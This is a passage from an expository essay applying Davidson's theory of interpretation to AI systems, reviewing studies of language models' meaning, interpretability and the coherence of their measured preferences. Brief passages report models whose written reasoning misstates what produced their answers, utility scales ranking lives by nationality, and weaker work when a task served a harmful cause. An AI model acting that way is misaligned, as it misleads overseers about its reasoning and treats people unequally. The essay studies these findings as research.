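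Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge one another's mistakes every day and often agree, so they must already share assumptions of this sort. We can't simply ask people what these assumptions are, because opinions about what is rational differ between cultures and individuals, and one person's opinion can change. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued with volunteers about a well-known puzzle about gambles, some changed their minds about which answer was rational.

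The result holds even for a machine that predicts people perfectly, so the enormous improvement in machines since 2017 doesn't get around it. A machine trained on what people write could pick up our usual judgments about mistakes. But it would still need the assumption that people mostly mean what they write and are mostly right about themselves, because writing is also behavior, and an anti-rational author would produce the same sentences.

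Unlike such a machine, Lewis's interpreter can also look inside Karl's head. This might reveal that someone never compares the houses and picks the largest out of habit. It is less clear that it would reveal the minus signs. If some quantity in the renter's brain is always highest for the house she picks, it could measure either how much she wants that house or how much she dislikes it.

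## Applying the principle to AI systems

The thing we interpret can also be a machine. Davidson discussed this case in two 1990 essays, "Turing's Test" and "Representation and Interpretation". He concluded that a computer might think, but we could never find out just by exchanging messages with it.

### What Davidson asked of a machine

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator types questions to a hidden person and a hidden computer, and tries to work out which is which. Davidson simplifies the test by removing the person, so the interrogator questions a single object and must decide whether it is thinking.

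If a machine answers in perfect English and seems to know a lot about the world, Davidson accepts that this can't be an accident and that somebody's thought must be responsible, but that thought may be the programmer's. Someone who understood English could have linked the machine's words to one another so well that its answers make sense to us, even though the machine has never connected a word with a thing.

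Davidson would let the interrogator see the machine and its surroundings, and check whether its talk of dogs has anything to do with dogs. Even that might not be enough. He imagines a person who learned the word "dog" from "cogs", creatures that look exactly like dogs but aren't. When this person meets a dog and says "That's a dog", he is wrong, because his word refers to cogs. A computer with a camera and a suitable program could likewise say "dog" whenever a dog walked past without having learned anything from a dog, and Davidson sees no reason to think it would mean anything by the word.

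Davidson applied this requirement of a history even to a copy of himself. If lightning struck a rotten log in a swamp and by chance produced his exact physical double, the double would seem to recognize his friends, but it would have no thoughts because it would have no history. He didn't think it mattered whether a thinker was born or built, or whether it was made of silicon or some other material.

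His other requirement is breadth. To want to win at chess, you have to understand what winning is, which involves knowing about rules, games and doing things for their own sake. Your desire to win also has to compete with other desires, and may fade if you keep losing. A program that only plays chess has none of this, even though we say it wants to win.

Machines can easily satisfy the coherence axioms for preferences. If a chess program gives every position a score and always moves to the highest-scoring position it can reach, its ranking of positions is complete and transitive, and more consistent than any human player's. Davidson would still deny that the program prefers anything, since its ranking has no connection to a wider set of beliefs and desires.

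### The dispute over language models

In 1990 a computer could report that Alitalia Flight 19 left Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30. Davidson said that the computer didn't know this, because it didn't know what a flight was, where Turin was, or that Tuesday was a day of the week. A language model, a program trained to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, can answer questions about all three, so a lack of related information is no longer the obvious obstacle to attributing knowledge to a computer.

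Davidson's requirement about causal history is harder for language models to meet. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that a causal chain does connect cats to language models, since cats cause people to write about them and that writing shapes the model's internal states related to cats. Davidson could object that this chain runs through other people's thoughts, much as the simpler machine's answers depended on its programmer. People also learn about most things second-hand, but he held that in the most basic cases the thing itself must have caused the thought, and a model that has only received text has no such cases. Goldstein and Levinstein point out, though, that many models now also take in pictures and some control robot arms, so Davidson's requirement excludes some models but not all.

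Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words mean something only if the speaker has the right intentions, and that language models have none. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is a piece of sports equipment, and everyone else assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still say she spoke falsely, because she meant the animal. They extend the point from ambiguous words to all words, since any sound or mark could mean anything until a speaker's intention connects it with the conventions of some language.

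The example is convincing about Sita. But the conclusion about language models also depends on their having no intentions, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about. An interpretationist will say that we have to try interpreting the model first, and that if attributing intentions to it makes good sense of what it does, it has them. And even if its sentences mean nothing, it might still have preferences, since animals show preferences among sugar solutions without saying anything.

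Goldstein and Levinstein therefore look at what models do. Some now work as programming agents that break a large task into parts, write code, run tests, and change the plan when a test fails. We would naturally say that such an agent wants the tests to pass and believes that the bug is in a certain file. But a user gives the agent its goal, and Goldstein and Levinstein describe current agents as starting each session with no memory of the last.

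Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. If a small change in the wording of a question changes what a model does, it is hard to see the model as pursuing a single goal. One reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so the one playing chess with you need not share the goals of the one that wrote poetry yesterday. Another is that all the different answers serve a single goal, such as pleasing the user. This second reply needs some independent check, because almost any answer could count as an attempt to please somebody. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

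### Looking inside

Davidson thought that knowing a machine's entire program wouldn't tell us what the machine thinks. He compares this to counting animals as they pass after you have forgotten the words "sheep" and "goat". You can still list the goats as animals 3, 9, 10 and 11, but the list doesn't let you classify the next animal or say that goats have horns. Similarly, we might describe every state of a machine in the language of its program without being able to say which are beliefs about dogs, because a program specifies how symbols lead to other symbols but not what they refer to.

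Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, is more hopeful. He contrasts Davidson, who started from behavior, with Lewis, who allowed his interpreter all the physical facts about Karl. For AI systems, he proposes starting from the computational facts, including the network's structure, internal activity and history, and any relevant facts about its surroundings. The long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of what a system believes and wants. An entry for a chess player might record the goal of winning, the judgment that a certain queen move will probably win, and the goal of making that move.

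Chalmers avoids part of Davidson's objection, which concerned the program alone, because he includes the system's surroundings. He still needs a theory of what makes an internal state a belief about one thing rather than another, and he says nobody has a complete one. Most candidate theories are based on what information a state carries and what the system uses that state for.

Researchers have made some progress with beliefs, or at least with something like them. In one study, which Chalmers discusses, as do Goldstein and Levinstein, researchers trained a language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They trained a simpler program, called a probe, to identify what was on each square from the model's internal activity, and it was wrong only 1.7% of the time. When they altered the activity to correspond to a white piece instead of a black one, the model made moves that suited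 the altered board.

Goals are harder to detect with a probe, because researchers need to know the right answers already to train one. They can look at an Othello board, but they have no independent list of a model's goals. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning may mention goals, but Chalmers warns that it is often an inaccurate account of what produced the answer.

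Chalmers also suggests that we needn't settle whether machines have minds, because we can speak of goals in a thinner sense, in which even a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees. That is a sensible way to proceed with the research. But having a goal in this sense doesn't require the broad background that Davidson thought necessary, so finding such goals in a machine wouldn't show that it has preferences in his sense.

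### Measuring a model's preferences

Most research on language models' preferences relies on behavior alone. Researchers describe two options, ask the model to pick one, and repeat this for many pairs. They say the model "chooses" the option its answer names, which leaves open whether the model wants anything.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues made this approach well known with *Utility Engineering* (2025). They fitted a utility scale to each model's choices and found that the choices of more capable models fitted a single scale better and were less often cyclic. Disturbingly, some of the scales placed the lives of people of some nationalities above those of others.

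The method assumes that an option's utility wobbles a little each time the model considers it, so that

chance of choosing A over B = Φ[(u(A) − u(B)) / s]

where s is the amount of noise and Φ is the area under a standard bell curve up to that point. If the two utilities are equal, the model picks A half the time. If they differ by s, it picks the better option 84% of the time, and if they differ by twice as much, 98%.

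Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated this with seven models. The options came from four areas: saving the lives of members of various religions, saving the lives of people from various countries, saving the lives of animals of various species, and adopting various policies. The 28 resulting utility scales correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them, and the least accurate scale predicted 88.9%.

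This consistency is high, but some of it may be due to easy comparisons. A model that simply picks the larger number of lives will look coherent. The policies had no such number to compare, and average accuracy on them was the lowest of the four areas, at 92.1%.

Zhou and Ackerman then asked whether the models' preferences affected anything else they did. They had each model write essays, reports on technical failures and summaries of grant proposals, and translate from Chinese. The instructions said that the work was for a competition and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if it won. That outcome was high on the model's own preference scale in one version of the instructions and low in the other. Three other language models, which were not shown the promised outcome, judged which piece of work was better.

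Across 8,400 pairs, the preferred outcome made no clear difference. The researchers also tried other changes to the instructions, to make sure that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges would notice:

| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, against a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort, against not urged | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class", against "You are skilled" | 61.2% |
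| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

Urging a model to make an effort clearly improved its work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while offering it an outcome it "preferred" produced no clear improvement in any of them.

Davidson would have considered this result significant, because he thought an attitude depends on its connections with other attitudes and actions. A preference that affects only answers to questions about preferences has very few such connections. But the result doesn't prove the preferences are unreal. A human translator might much rather save dogs than lizards and still translate equally well for either cause. The models may also have given little weight to an imaginary sponsor. Harmful outcomes did make the work worse, so a promised outcome can affect it. However, the researchers chose causes that training had probably taught the models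 to avoid, rather than taking them from each model's own scale.

### Cycles that noise doesn't explain

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, doubt that a single scale correctly describes language models' preferences. They gave seven openly available models every possible pair from each of four sets of 50 items and asked, depending on the set, which of two jokes was funnier, which city was larger, which isotope had the longer half-life, or which of two people a runaway car should hit. They varied the wording of the instructions and showed every pair in both orders.

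If each model had a single ranking of the options and the same amount of noise for each, its choices would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, apart from chance variation. In almost every case, the choices violated this condition by more than chance would explain, even among answers to one wording with the options in one order. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

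Most of these violations are weaker evidence than that cycle. Suppose a model has the single ranking a, b, c, but its utility for a is much noisier than its fairly steady utilities for b and c. It might choose a over b 63% of the time, b over c 98% of the time, and a over c 74% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 98% for the last pair, so the model fails the test even though it has only one ranking. Failing the test rules out a single ranking with *equal* noise. But this kind of unequal noise can't produce a cycle among the majority choices, so it doesn't explain GPT-OSS 20B's choices among the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

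Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers come from several rankings, each internally consistent. They call this a "parliament of thoughts", because models learn from text written by people with incompatible values. To test the idea, they allowed up to five rankings per model and calculated how many it effectively used. On the runaway car, Gemma 4 31B used one, while DeepSeek-R1 14B used 4.89. The figure for choices collected from a large number of people was 2.57. Several rankings usually predicted new choices at least as well as one, with the largest gains for half-lives and the runaway car.

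Better prediction doesn't establish that the rankings are separate sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B also needed several rankings for the sizes of cities. Denver came third in two of them and 41st in the main one, though it is the 19th largest city in the United States. The model seems to be confused about Denver rather than using different standards for what makes a city large. The figure of 4.89 is also hard to interpret, because it is almost the maximum the researchers allowed, and in trials on artificial data their method became less reliable at five rankings. They acknowledge that noise affecting several options together could look like several rankings, and that they have no independent evidence for the ones they found.

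### Twelve sets of moral choices

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) instead used the probabilities that a language model calculates for every word it might output next. They measured how strongly a model favored each option by reading the probabilities of "1" and "2", without repeating the question.

They asked five models which of two acts was morally worse. Each act broke one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for others' physical well-being. There were six groups of seven acts, from the more serious to the less, and the researchers showed every pair in both orders. That made 12 sets of 21 choices for each model, and 60 sets in all:

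| Requirement | Sets that met it, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| The more probable answers fit one ranking | 36 |
| They fit one ranking, each with a probability of at least 90% | 8 |
| The probabilities fit some mixture of rankings | 13 |

No model met any of these requirements in all 12 of its sets. GPT-5.2 came closest, with one ranking fitting 10 of them.

These figures can sound worse than they are. With seven options, coin-toss answers would fit a ranking only about once in 400 attempts, so 36 out of 60 shows a great deal of structure. A decisive model can also easily fail the mixture requirement. If it assigns probability 1 to a being worse than b and to b being worse than c, but only 0.5 to a being worse than c, then 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which breaks the triangle inequality. The researchers also read the probabilities directly, with no sampling error to allow for, so even a tiny departure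 could count as a failure.

The order effect is more damaging. In 26 of 30 comparisons, showing the same pairs the other way round changed the model's ranking or its violations. In one set, the model Grok ranked a woman who swerves to run over a squirrel as the worst of seven wrongdoers. When the researchers reversed the order, she came sixth, and the worst was a man who cancels a blind date as soon as he sees the woman.

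Transitivity alone can't detect this problem. Suppose a model always picks whichever act comes first on the page. If the experimenter orders every pair according to a fixed list, the model's answers will form a perfect ranking that matches the list. Reversing the order within each pair will then reverse the ranking. Grok's two rankings of those seven acts are very nearly opposites.

Averaging can hide all this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both the single-ranking and the mixture requirements, and all four put physical harm first and disloyalty last. For three of them, the average ranking didn't match the ranking in any individual set. Davidson also found almost no inconsistency when he pooled each person's choices in the Carlsmith study, but he was pooling repeated choices between the same options, whereas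 Wasson and colleagues pooled different acts under the same heading. In every group, people had rated the physical harm as more serious than the disloyalty, so the models may just have been responding to that difference.

The researchers had to turn off the models' ability to reason before answering, because they couldn't read the probabilities otherwise. A model that reasons first might be more consistent or less consistent.

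### Three ways to read the data

We could say that a model has one ranking and expresses it imperfectly, that it has several rankings, or that it has no preferences about the matter in question. The same model might fit different descriptions in different areas. For example, it could have a firm ranking of policies but no preferences about blind dates, only habits of phrasing.

In experiments on people, apparently cyclic preferences may reflect a change of mind between questions. With a language model, we can rule this out by asking each question in a fresh copy of the same conversation, so that only the question differs. We can still explain a cycle away by redescribing the options, though, because a model may respond to differences in wording or position that we consider trivial.

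Fresh copies would also help us to tell the three readings apart. Asking all the questions in one conversation is a poor test, because the model can see its earlier answers and may simply continue the pattern. Instead, researchers could begin a conversation that sets a certain tone or character, copy it, and ask one question in each copy. They could then do the same with a different beginning. The readings lead us to expect different results:

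| Test | One ranking plus noise | Several rankings | No preferences here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse or reword the question | Ranking stays the same | Each ranking stays the same | Ranking follows the wording or position |
| Ask in copies of one conversation | Answers mostly fit the ranking | Answers mostly fit one ranking, if the conversation has settled which | Answers fit a ranking only by luck or habit |
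| Begin the conversation differently | Same ranking | Perhaps a different ranking | No stable pattern |
| Offer the option as a reason to do something else | Behavior may follow the ranking | Behavior may follow the current ranking | No effect |

The idea of several rankings is easiest to take literally when a model reasons before it answers, because its reasoning could go differently each time. When a model answers at once, the same question produces the same probabilities every time, so the model has hardly any chance to switch between rankings. In that case, the several rankings may only be a useful summary of the probabilities. Chawla and colleagues say only that models behave *as if* they had several rankings.

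Access to the model's internals would allow a more direct test. Suppose researchers found some internal quantity that was higher for whichever option the model was about to choose, whatever the wording or order. They could then raise it artificially for one option, as in the Othello study. If the model chose that option more often, made better plans for getting it and worked harder when it was the reward, we would have good reason to speak of a preference. If only the answers "1" and "2" changed, we would have found only the mechanism for answering the question. To tell whether the model had several preference rankings or one, researchers could look for distinct internal states that went with each ranking.

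We would still need charity to interpret this evidence, because an anti-rational account, like the one given of the renter, would fit it too. Chalmers rules out such accounts with the principle that a system will do what it believes will bring about what it desires. He calls this principle plausibly constitutive of belief and desire. It is a modest version of Davidson's claim, since it connects desires with actions but doesn't require the desires to be transitive.

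### Will capable agents be coherent?

Some researchers expect AI systems to become coherent as they become more capable, even if today's systems are not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the risks of advanced AI, makes the best-known case for this. In *Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities* (2019), he argues that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will waste things it cares about. Imagine a hospital that spends $1 million to save one life but won't spend $100,000 to save another. It could save more lives for the same cost by moving money from the first treatment to the second. Elsewhere he concludes that once training has improved an agent enough, people won't be able to predict any particular way in which it will be incoherent, because training will already have removed the mistakes they could foresee.

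If Davidson is right, agents are largely coherent by definition. We can't use that definition to predict what engineers will build, and they might build something enormously capable that doesn't qualify as an agent in Davidson's sense. Even a largely coherent agent can have cyclic preferences, as the renter example shows. Yudkowsky needs much more than this, since a utility function requires the full set of axioms. Davidson's definition doesn't guarantee completeness or independence, so it can't support a prediction that AI systems will satisfy them.

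In *Coherence Arguments Do Not Entail Goal-Directed Behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects to the claim as a prediction. He points out that any behavior maximizes some utility function if the function can apply to entire histories of the world. For example, an agent might swap houses in a circle and pay a fee each time. If we assign a utility of 1 to the history in which it makes exactly those swaps, and 0 to every other history, the agent maximizes utility perfectly. We can construct a similar function for a robot that only twitches.

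This is the same trick as redescribing Mr. S.'s job offers to remove his cycle. If we can describe the outcomes after seeing the behavior, "capable agents will be coherent" rules out nothing. It becomes a real prediction only if we specify the outcomes beforehand, such as lives saved or money left at the end of the year. Even then, we can't tell from the coherence axioms whether an agent will care about outcomes of that sort rather than about twitching.

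The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to the argument on different grounds in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). He argues that, contrary to what Yudkowsky and others had suggested, no theorem proves that an agent must maximize expected utility or else be open to exploitation. Representation theorems assume the axioms, and an agent can violate at least one of them, completeness, without losing anything.

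Suppose an agent has no preference between a lake house and a town house, and still has none if the rent on the lake house goes up by $50 a month. It does prefer the cheaper lake house to the more expensive one. It might swap the cheaper lake house for the town house, and then the town house for the more expensive lake house, and so lose $50 a month for nothing. This example is meant to show that an agent with incomplete preferences can't avoid such losses. Thornley answers that it can, by never choosing an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. It will then refuse the last swap, although its preferences are still incomplete. To follow this policy, the agent has to remember what it has turned down. Once it has given up the cheaper lake house, it also behaves just as if it preferred the town house to the more expensive lake house, so an observer who saw only its later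 choices might think its preferences more complete than they are.

This reply doesn't help an agent with cyclic preferences, and the prediction is better supported in this case. If training rewards an agent for ending up with more money, and a cycle keeps costing it money, we should expect training to weaken the cycle. Experiments could refute this claim about what training does.

The evidence so far is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found fewer cycles in more capable models, as Yudkowsky would expect. The models that Chawla and colleagues tested included Gemma 3 12B and the newer, larger Gemma 4 31B. For the runaway car, the newer model needed one ranking and the older model needed about two. For jokes, the newer model needed about three and the older model needed one. Wasson and colleagues' results also let us predict one way in which the models they tested will probably be incoherent: reversing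 the options will change their ranking.

However, none of those models lost anything by changing its answer about the squirrel. Yudkowsky's argument concerns mistakes that leave an agent worse off, so a fairer test would use agents that carry out long tasks with a real budget. Researchers would define a good result in advance, offer the agents a series of trades that exploit any cycle in their preferences, and compare how much agents of different ability lose.
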